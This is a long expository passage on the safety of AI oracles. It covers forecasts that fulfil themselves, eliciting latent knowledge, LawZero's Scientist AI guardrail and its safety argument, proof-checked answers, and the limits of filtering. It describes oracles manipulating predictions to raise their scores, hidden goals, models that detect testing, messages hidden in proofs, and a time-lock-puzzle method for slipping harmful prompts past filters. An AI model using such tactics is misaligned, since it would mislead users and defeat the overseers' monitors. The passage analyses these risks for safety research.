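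Proper scoring rules lose their guarantee in this setting. The squared penalty and the version with the extra F² were interchangeable under erasure, but they give very different results for published forecasts of company 20. The squared penalty is smallest at o = 10.5. The other version equals 2oF − o², which becomes 8.4o + 0.2o² when F = 4.2 + 0.6o, and this rises without limit as o increases. An oracle rewarded by that rule would announce the highest profit it could, as long as people kept reacting in the same way.

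Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied how general this failure is. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen after it is announced. For every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the true estimate gets the best average score), they found situations where exactly one forecast is a fixed point and a different forecast scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point.

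A better scoring rule helps only in simple cases. With two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as accurate as they like. But the stakes then vary greatly with the true probability. A human expert might have millions of dollars at stake when it is near two-thirds, and a few cents when it is near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the announced and true probabilities was 0.10. The simulations used simple linear reactions, so that figure is only a rough guide to real forecasts.

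Even a perfectly accurate oracle could have several forecasts to choose from. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Announcing a probability of 10%, 60% or 90% makes that probability correct. The squared-error rule gives the same expected score to 10% and 90%, and a lower one to 60%. An oracle that reported only accurate forecasts would therefore have no reason to prefer 10%, under which the bank probably survives, to 90%.

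The danger of manipulation depends on how developers train the system. A model that learns to predict historical data cannot improve its training score by changing the future, since those outcomes are already settled. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways the incentive could still appear. A model might learn to search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Or developers might keep the models with the best record on published forecasts, which favours models that made their own forecasts come true.

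### Ways to use forecasts that people hear

One alternative to hiding a forecast is to make it conditional on what people do next. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid example. If the forecast is for many infections, officials impose social distancing and there are few. If the forecast is for few, they do nothing and there are many, so no single forecast can be right. The forecaster can instead predict many infections without distancing and few with it. Both predictions remain true whatever officials decide, provided that the predictions affect infections only through that decision.

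Conditional forecasts create a new opportunity for manipulation, because the oracle can influence which action people choose. Hudson repeats an example in which one action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. The oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it reports both chances honestly, people choose the first action and the oracle's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the first action has only a 20% chance but reports the second accurately, people choose the second, which is worse but easier to predict, and the expected score improves to −0.56.

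Hudson proposes asking two or more predictors and scoring each by how far it beats the others. Steering people towards a predictable action raises every predictor's raw score equally, so none gains an advantage from it. Hudson proves that if the predictors know the true probabilities, people end up choosing the action they would prefer if they knew those probabilities themselves. In a simple simulated environment, training models this way also removed manipulation they had already learned. Two low-bandwidth oracles can collude because an escape would reward both, whereas Hudson's predictors can gain only when others lose. They could still collude if they found a source of reward outside the contest.

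Heitzig would let the forecast influence people but take away the oracle's freedom to choose among self-fulfilling answers. Suppose a founder asks how likely a start-up is to succeed, and investors will read the reply. Announcing 0.1 would make 0.1 correct, and the same is true of 0.8 and 0.9. An oracle that picks one of these is making a decision about the founder's future with no basis in the question. Heitzig's oracle instead reports a set of values determined by a fixed mathematical rule. This is the smallest set that contains exactly the outcomes people could bring about by acting on the set or any part of it.

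For simple questions where people's reactions rise steadily with the forecast, the answer is a range. It runs from what would happen without a forecast to the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasting would reach. For company 20, that would be 6 to 10.5. An investor may find such a range too wide to be useful. The basic version of the rule can also miss self-fulfilling values outside the range, though Heitzig gives a variant that includes them all. Heitzig offers the rule for use in a predictor called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training this predictor so that it has no stake in what its answers cause.

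## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to have no stake in its answers

An oracle with no reason to manipulate anyone can still give answers that leave out information it contains. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Rewarding the answers that people judge correct can teach a model to keep leaving such information out.

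In their example, an AI system operates the locks and other machinery of a vault that holds a diamond, and the owners watch the diamond through a camera. The system chooses its actions by predicting what the camera will show. Suppose a thief removes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the lens. The footage looks normal, but the system may represent the theft internally, because it had to model the thief to predict the footage.

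The owners therefore train a "reporter", a component that reads the system's internal state and answers whether the diamond is still there. The only labels they can train it on come from people who have watched the footage. The reporter could be a direct translator, which reports what the system represents about the diamond, or a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Suppose people label 1,000 recordings and thieves fool them in ten. The translator matches 990 of the labels and the simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. If the owners discard every doubtful recording, both match every remaining label, and training still does not favour the translator.

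Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several remedies, such as penalising reporters that are slow or complicated, and found a way each could fail. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues still described the problem as not fully resolved. They also cite evidence that current models can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, so good test answers are weaker evidence of what a model represents.

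In a conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) settled for a narrower guarantee, that people can trust the system's confident answers even if it sometimes answers "unknown" to something it could have worked out. The vault's owners would treat "unknown" as a reason to sound the alarm. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025, is trying to build such a system, called Scientist AI.

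### A predictor of what is true

The central component of Scientist AI takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it might return 0.05 for "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". A language model, by contrast, calculates how likely different words are to come next.

Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a broad set of possible explanations and reweighting them by how well they fit the evidence. In symbols, for a statement y and a context x,

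P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n).

Here D_n is a fixed set of n records, and P_0 is the "prior", the starting distribution over explanations, which might favour those with short descriptions. No computer could calculate P_n exactly for every statement that language can express, so a neural network, Q, learns to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call Q honest, even if it is wrong, when its answers depend on the prior, the model and the data, and not on the consequences of giving them.

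Harder questions call for reasoning. A component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, Q gives each one a probability, and the system combines the results. For the question of whether a damaged bridge will reopen by May, the Explainer might propose "the steel arrives by March". If Q gives that a probability of 70%, and gives reopening 90% with the steel and 20% without it, the answer is

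0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

People can read and question the intermediate statements. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call the component that produces arguments the generator and the one that evaluates them the estimator. They would tolerate a generator that sometimes produces misleading or self-serving arguments, because the estimator decides how much weight each argument gets.

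The narrower guarantee about confident answers applies only to statements that are definitely true or false, which seems to exclude most questions about the future. Bengio avoids this problem by asking about the probability itself. "The probability of an accident is between 90% and 95%" is definitely true or false once the prior and the data are fixed, even though nobody yet knows whether the accident will happen. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of large amounts of data and computation, and even then a few questions may get overconfident answers.

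### Storing claims as who said what

Before training the predictor, LawZero would convert the raw text in a process called contextualisation. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer code and proven mathematical results enter the data as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a record that someone made a claim, with the source, place and date. The statement that Ptolemy wrote "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is safe to learn from because it is true, even though his claim is false. If people flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, the predictor would learn more about the people making them, and would not have to become more likely to judge the claims true.

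The predictor must still decide how much each claim counts as evidence. Suppose it gives a new painkiller a 10% chance of working, and the manufacturer's website then announces that it works. If the manufacturer would announce this 90% of the time for a working drug and 60% of the time for a useless one, the probability rises only to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

If an independent laboratory would announce success for only 10% of useless drugs, the same announcement from it would raise the probability that the drug works to 50%.

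In the vault example, contextualisation turns the two reporters into two different questions. "The guard stated that the diamond is in the vault" is about what a person would say, while "The diamond is in the vault" is about the diamond, so a user who wants the truth uses the second form, which is reserved for facts. The footage would also have to enter the data as a record of what the camera captured, not as proof that the diamond is there.

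This works only if the factual form keeps its meaning in areas where the data contain few established facts. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the Explainer to include "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever somebody has claimed X. The predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true to explain why the person made it. They expect true explanations to fit best because one fact can account for many separate reports, measurements and contradictions, but they treat this as an assumption that needs testing. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan might be hardest, he named the risk that these unobserved statements would drift from their ordinary meanings.

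### Removing any reward for consequences

Even with good data, training could reward a predictor for making its own forecasts come true. LawZero's safeguard is consequence invariance, the requirement that no training signal depend on what an answer brings about. Developers must not reward a predictor, or choose between saved versions of it, because users liked its answers or its published forecasts came true. They also must not train it to reduce its expected future errors. Developers compare its probabilities only with what the fixed data support, but they can add what happened after an answer was published to the data for a new predictor.

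Consequence invariance doesn't prevent the predictor from forecasting the effects of its own answers. The counterfactual oracle imagines that nobody reads its answer, but Scientist AI's predictor learns to answer questions of the form "if the system announced q, how likely would y be?" Separate code then looks for an announcement that would remain correct after people heard it:

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q)),

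where "do" marks something the system brings about, as opposed to something it observes. In the earlier example of a newspaper forecasting a bank run, announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% would all satisfy this equation. The code must choose between them by an explicit rule, perhaps by picking the one with the least predicted harm. Somebody is still choosing between a bank that survives and one that fails, but the choice is now in a rule that auditors can read. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

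Bengio and colleagues also give consequence invariance a mathematical definition. Let σ be a reshuffling of future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

for every such σ, so it treats alike any futures that the prior cannot tell apart.

They illustrate the definition with a counter that moves one step left or right along a line. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability the predictor gives, within limits of 25% and 75%, so any prediction in that range is correct. A predictor could therefore steer the counter towards +10 by giving 75% whenever the counter is to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right. But swapping left and right is one of the permitted reshufflings, so a consequence-invariant predictor that gives 75% at +5 must give 25% at −5 and 50% at zero. It therefore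 cannot steer the counter to +10 from every position. It could still steer the counter towards zero, because that rule stays the same when left and right are swapped.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior passes this test. A half-trained network almost certainly fails it, so they apply the requirement to the training process instead. They concede that compliance is hard to verify by observing a system's behaviour.

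### The toxin example

A predictor with no stake in its answers would answer a poisoner's questions as it would anyone else's, so LawZero adds a guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user enters a statement that following steps X, Y and Z would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin.

1. The predictor estimates a 55% probability that the statement is true.
2. Before anyone sees that figure, the system asks how likely its release is to cause an outcome the designers have marked as harmful. The estimate is 30%.
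3. The system compares this risk with the risk if it gives no answer. The increase is above the permitted threshold, so it withholds the 55% and returns "noprediction".

The formal version measures the increase in log-odds:

Δ = logit(risk if released) − logit(risk if withheld), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The system abstains if Δ reaches a threshold α. Δ measures how much difference the answer makes to the risk, so it can be small even when the risk is high. LawZero doesn't give the risk without an answer, but if it were 1%, Δ would be about 3.75. If it were 29%, because the user could easily find the recipe elsewhere, Δ would be about 0.05, and a system with a lenient threshold might release the answer.

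Withholding an answer can also do harm, for example when someone asks whether two medicines are dangerous together. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious option, and leave cases where it isn't for separate analysis.

Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose α is 0.1 and the system releases 50 answers that each add 0.09 to the log-odds of the same disaster. Each answer passes the guardrail, but if the increases add up, the probability of disaster rises from 1% to about 48%. A real deployment would therefore need a limit on total risk as well as on the risk from each answer.

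### The safety argument of July 2026

In July 2026 LawZero released a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The accompanying announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls the argument a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. Bengio and colleagues group predictors by "loss", a measure of how far they are from the posterior overall. They then define two quantities:

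- R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any of these groups when the networks are random, before training.
- C is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a group.

At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If one random predictor in a billion were dangerous at the worst level of loss, and training multiplied that fraction by no more than 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

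The proof is short because the overall probability is an average over the groups. Whether the result is reassuring depends on the sizes of C and R, which nobody can calculate directly.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the 1% illustrative and rightly do not assume independence in the theorem, since a single flaw that made the guardrail rate this chatbot's replies as safe would produce all 10,000 errors together.

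Rarity before training is also weak evidence about what training will produce. In his talk, Bengio estimated that random moves would beat a reasonable opponent at Go about once in 10²⁰⁰ attempts, but programs learn to win because their training rewards winning. He replies that nothing in Scientist AI's training would reward danger, so training should not steer the system toward it. The argument therefore relies heavily on C being small. The theorem requires only that C be finite, and if C were large enough, the bound would exceed 1 and rule nothing out.

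It also relies on several other assumptions:

- Nobody has chosen the data or the prior in order to steer the system towards a harmful result.
- The training objective has the posterior as its only perfect solution, and gives enough weight to questions about harm.
- The posterior would itself be safe to use behind the guardrail over a whole series of answers.

A weaker result does not require C to be small. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so it ends up safe if the posterior is safe. This result does not rule out the system passing through a dangerous stage during training.

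Neither result covers deliberate misuse, interactions between several predictors, or honest mistakes, such as wrongly judging a reactor design to be safe because the data are poor. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so a hazard that has left no trace in the data would not count against a predictor that ignored it.

### Few experiments so far

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments. They specify what contextualisation must achieve but don't provide a finished method. LawZero's research page lists one experimental study, which tests existing language models rather than Scientist AI. In that study, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. This result is relevant to whether a model might recognise its own training, but it doesn't show that a disinterested predictor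 would work.

Researchers could test parts of the 2026 argument. They could ask the same question in the factual form and in the "someone said" form, and check whether the answers differ where they should. They could also reword or translate questions to see whether the probabilities stay the same, and search for dangerous predictors among networks with similar loss. Finding many would disprove the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

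Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These would initially be used to monitor other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that seem too risky.

### The limits of filtering

That first use faces a theoretical obstacle. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some AI systems cannot be made safe by an outside filter.

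Their main result concerns a filter that reads users' prompts and runs much faster than the model it protects. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In one design, the solver has to square a number over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number N. Someone who knows the prime factors of N can take a shortcut. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else must do the squarings one after another, so using more computers doesn't help.

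An attacker can put a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hide the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt by using it to determine choices of wording that would otherwise be random. The powerful model has time to recover and solve the puzzle, but the filter does not. The filter can't just reject anything suspicious, because it can't distinguish these prompts from innocent ones. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the result extends to any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical algorithm.

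Checking the model's outputs does not solve the problem. Ball and colleagues show that for any model, there is another that runs about as fast and produces harmful outputs that no efficient filter can tell apart from the original's outputs. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof assumes that neither the filter nor the model has access to the standard used to judge harm, as when a plan's damage becomes clear only after someone carries it out.

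Ball and colleagues apply these results to Scientist AI by name. A guardrail weaker than the system it watches will miss some harmful requests. They ask why anyone would use the untrusted system if the guardrail is equally intelligent and costs about the same to run. They similarly question using one Scientist AI to check another, since the check seems unnecessary if the design makes such systems trustworthy.

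These theorems show that unfilterable systems can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof is contrived. A guardrail can also be useful without catching everything. The objection is most serious for an untrusted system that is far more capable than its guardrail or is working with the attacker. It matters less when Scientist AI checks its own answers for misuse, because the same predictor produces and checks the answers and, if the safety argument holds, has no hidden goal to conceal. The guardrail then depends on the claim that training won't create hidden goals.

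### Hidden goals that arise anyway

A training objective doesn't fully determine what a network learns, as Wei Dai pointed out about counterfactual oracles. A network trained only to predict could develop a goal of its own, predict accurately in almost every case, and underestimate harm in the few that mattered to that goal.

Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would have to reveal its reasoning through the Explainer or make a coordinated pattern of errors, which training would penalise. But the penalty could be very small. If questions about harm carry 1% of the weight in training and the network misjudges one in a million of them, the errors would affect one part in 100 million of the objective, which would be hard to notice among ordinary mistakes. Bengio and colleagues recognise that such localised errors can occur at any level of loss, and rely on the claim that few arrangements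 of them would support a harmful plan. They also concede that a network might represent things it cannot put into words, which the Explainer would not reveal.

LawZero's full design starts from a randomly initialized network, because a language model trained on human writing may already imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Researchers could adapt an existing language model much more cheaply, but they could then no longer assume the neutral start that the safety argument relies on.

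### The cost of catching up

Bengio discussed the cost of Scientist AI in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support. Building a model to match the leading companies' systems would cost billions of dollars. Wiblin's summary mentions critics who fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

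Bengio answered that the design can reuse most of the data and techniques behind today's models, and might be more capable because it learns what is true instead of what people would say. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably invest heavily in a method that improved their products. Bengio thought competition kept companies focused on small improvements to what they already had, and pointed out that he hadn't yet published the mathematics.

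Neither explanation shows that the method will be competitive. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Scientist AI would retain enough information to reproduce a language model's predictions, but that doesn't establish how much computing it would need to reach the same ability. The computing requirement is a problem even if the plan is only to sell a guardrail, because a guardrail gets less reliable the further it falls behind the system it monitors.

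### Building agents on the predictor

Scientist AI began as an alternative to agents, but Bengio told Wiblin that the next step after the guardrail is to build an agent. People can ask an honest predictor how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal without breaking a safety rule. A program that repeatedly runs this query and takes the best action is an agent. Karnofsky's tool worked in much the same way, except that it displayed the best action and left a person to decide.

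Bengio and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that the agent's goals would be written in code that people can inspect, rather than hidden in the network. Bengio also believes he can extend the mathematical guarantees to agents, but the argument released in July 2026 does not cover agents. LawZero lists them among its current research.

An agent would also run into the predictor's mistakes far more often. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 100,000. If users propose a few harmful plans a year, it will probably stop them all. An agent that considers a million harmful plans in search of the most effective one would find about ten that the guardrail approves. If those plans also score well on the user's goal, the agent will tend to choose them.

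The same difficulty applies to the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand this kind of search would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think their design can tolerate an imperfect definition because it affects only the guardrail. An agent that searches for actions that satisfy the definition would not have that protection.

### Who decides what counts as fact and as harm

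A predictor can be neutral in LawZero's sense, having no stake in the outcome, and still learn from slanted data, because somebody decides which records enter as facts. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, yet Bengio said in his talk that even claims in a scientific paper should normally count as things that someone said. The evidence on smoking is overwhelming, but an official unemployment rate is harder to classify, because it is partly a measurement and partly a government's statement based on its own definition of unemployment. A developer who entered one government's figures as facts and its critics' figures as claims would bias the predictor's answers without giving it any goal.

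Moral questions are harder still. The data can record that someone said torture is wrong, and the predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a given moral principle. But Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that it would find the moral truth, if there is one.

The designers must also specify which outcomes the guardrail should prevent and how much risk to allow. Bengio and colleagues suggest, for instance, preventing any one actor from concentrating economic or political resources beyond a specified threshold. A government and its opposition would probably disagree about the threshold. Bengio has said that defining right and wrong should be a social choice, preferably a democratic one. He told Wiblin that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power may be more likely than an accidental loss of control. LawZero's safety argument doesn't cover that risk, since whoever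 controls the system can rewrite the list of harms or remove the guardrail.

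## Answers that come with a checkable proof

People who rely on Scientist AI will have to trust the way LawZero trained it. Mathematical questions require much less trust, because an oracle can return a formal proof with its answer and a separate program can check the proof. Users then don't need to know what the oracle stands to gain, or to find out what it represents internally, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

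### The theorem-proving oracle

Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, connected proof checking with oracle safety. They distinguished the all-purpose superintelligent oracle from a "domain-specific oracle", a component that a person or a larger AI system consults on one subject. A flaw in such a component may be harmless by itself, but they worried that a larger system could exploit it to give people answers that were hard to verify while carrying out a plan without their knowledge.

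Their main example was computer algebra software, such as Maple and Mathematica, which solves equations and works out integrals. These programs are large collections of algorithms that don't always fit together. Given the equation (x − 1)²/(x − 1) = 0, a program may simplify the fraction to x − 1 and report the solution x = 1, although the original fraction is 0/0 at that point and therefore undefined. It may also give the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), which fails when n = −1.

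A theorem prover accepts a step only if it follows from axioms and earlier steps by a fixed rule. Sarma and Hay describe an experiment that joined the computer algebra system Maple to the theorem prover Isabelle to show that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 5. The claim holds at 5, where both sides are 5⁵. Isabelle then had to show that if it holds for some number x, it also holds for x + 1. Maple expanded (x + 1)⁵ into x⁵ + 5x⁴ + 10x³ + 10x² + 5x + 1, which Isabelle could compare with 5 × 5ˣ. Neither program could solve the problem alone, but an error in Maple's algebra could make the combined proof wrong unless something checks that step too.

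In the safest arrangement, the checker verifies everything. The user writes a statement S in a formal language, the oracle returns a proof π, and the checker checks whether π proves S. If the checker works correctly and the axioms are true, it accepts only true statements, however the oracle found π.

An oracle that must prove its answers still has some freedom. If it returns nothing, the user can't tell whether it failed to find a proof or withheld one. A long proof could also hide a message, because most theorems have many valid proofs and the oracle chooses among them. Armstrong and O'Rourke limited the length of answers to keep out dangerous messages. Operators could instead have the checker delete each proof and report only whether it is valid, though mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true.

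Sarma and Hay thought the consumer question-answering systems of their day, such as IBM's Watson, were poor subjects for research on oracles, because engineers built them in too many different ways and the designs seemed unlikely to last. Sarma and Hay expected more from computer algebra. By 2026 general language models were writing formal proofs, a task that had been "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, according to Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). Sarma and Hay's interest in proof checkers has held up better than their forecast, because with a checker nobody has to analyse the design of whatever wrote the proof.

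### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a flowing fluid. For a fluid of constant density, in suitable units, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is an outside force, such as the push from a propeller. The left side of the first equation is the fluid's acceleration, and the second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed.

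Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, known as a "blowup". In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them would settle it. To prove version A or B, a mathematician must show that the flow always stays smooth, while C and D require showing that it can break down, with a smooth outside force allowed.

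OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company gave these versions to separate groups of AI agents. About 10,000 agents in one group found a proof of C and D after 88 hours and 2.7 million messages. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the computing cost several million dollars, and the proof relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent a further 17 hours translating the argument into Lean, a widely used proof checker, and verifying it.

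The solution is a vortex that starts from rest, spirals inwards and speeds up without limit. Its energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. If a vortex halves in every dimension and its fluid moves twice as fast, it has an eighth of the volume and four times the energy per unit of volume, so its total energy halves.

The force was the difficult part. Rearranging the equation gives

f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − ν∇²u,

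so anyone can write down a flow that blows up and calculate the force that would produce it. Normally that force becomes infinite as well, which proves nothing interesting. In OpenAI's solution, the terms on the right grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

Lean verified each step of this argument. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI published the files, so anyone can run the check themselves rather than trust the company on the mathematics.

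### What people still had to judge

A proof checker cannot verify whether the formal statement matches the question people had in mind. Quanta Magazine calls this check the crucial part of verification that humans must still do. For example, Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone formalised it and forgot the word "positive", an oracle could return a valid disproof, 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Similarly, a version of the Navier–Stokes problem that required the force to be smooth only before the blowup, and not at that moment, would be far easier to prove, and Lean would accept the proof.

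Reading a statement and its definitions is much less work than reading its proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Reading one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. But people only need to read the part that defines the claim and check the assumptions, which Lean can list, to confirm that the proof adds none of its own.

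A mismatch between a question and its translation into formal language is easier to catch for famous problems, since they have settled wordings and many experts will check the translation. A user with a new question may have nobody else to check it. If that user lets the oracle do the translation, the oracle could prove something slightly different from what the user asked.

People can also doubt whether the official question was the right one. A sceptic might say that the outside force caused the Navier–Stokes blowup, even though the force was smooth. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University answered that objection with a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without any outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026), by the mathematician Terence Tao, describes the proof.

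A checked proof may not be new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that the model had only found solutions already in the literature. Lean would have accepted formal versions of those solutions, because it checks only whether a proof is valid. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), mathematicians must also judge whether a result matters.

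Lean also could not settle who deserved credit for the September result. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for most of a year and put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes both sides. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and says he got no answer. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work, but that it could not rule out some benefit from de-identified data. According to Live Science, OpenAI has also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. A mathematician who consults an oracle about unfinished work therefore has to trust its owner, even if the proof it returns can be checked independently.

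### Valid proofs that people don't yet understand

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. This means that a fast way to find one would also solve a huge class of problems that researchers believe have no fast solution. A programmer who knows this can stop looking for a fast method without understanding the proof.

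*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had yet understood it, or almost any of the other proofs. Some of the 372 results had no certificate. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper containing the proof impossible to read without AI help. She asked Astra what one component of the proof was for, and it pieced together an answer from claims scattered through the text.

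Lean doesn't verify ordinary-language explanations of a proof. A model can describe a valid proof wrongly, so a reader who wants to understand the theorem has to either trust the model again or check the explanation against the formal text.

Before AI wrote any proofs, mathematicians had already encountered valid ones they did not fully understand. In *Lean*, de Moura, who created the program of that name, describes how Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified it in Lean without fully understanding it. Scholze could explain his ideas to the team, but the Unique Games proof has no human author who can do the same.

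### Questions without a checker

Most questions that people would ask an oracle have no formal statement. One example is whether a research project is worth funding, which AI safety researchers would very much like help deciding.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and compared the models' choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, luck could move a guesser's score by up to ten points either way, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These models were not worse at everything, as an earlier model in the same series had formalised the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours.

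The experts' labels are opinions. If human judges agree with them only 77% of the time, a model that disagrees with a label may occasionally be right, and no program can check whether it is.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals, written by six models from literature that ended in 2025, with papers that people published in 2026. Expert reviewers, who did not know which were which, thought the AI proposals fell furthest behind in their chances of success and least behind in presentation. Someone who judges a proposal by reading it may therefore overestimate its chances of success.

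Skill at checkable tasks is also a weak guide to judgement. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) compares 11 models on a test of judgement and on automatically checked coding problems. GPT-5.5 came eighth on coding and second on judgement, while DeepSeek V4 Flash came fifth on coding and tenth on judgement. Scores on the two tended to rise together, but with so few models the correlation could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.89.

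*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Training probably contributes to this gap, because only the verifiable tasks have automatic rewards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, yet struggles to work out what its user wants. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits the test results.

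People can sometimes turn part of an open-ended question into a formal one. Sarma and Hay hoped that provers would help safety researchers verify software components of AI systems. For instance, a prover might show that a program never reads memory it shouldn't. Somebody would still have to decide whether that was the right property to prove.

### Correct answers too dangerous to publish

OpenAI could safely publish its Navier–Stokes proof because it concerns an infinitely fast vortex in an idealised fluid, but some correct answers are more useful to attackers. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat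 to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

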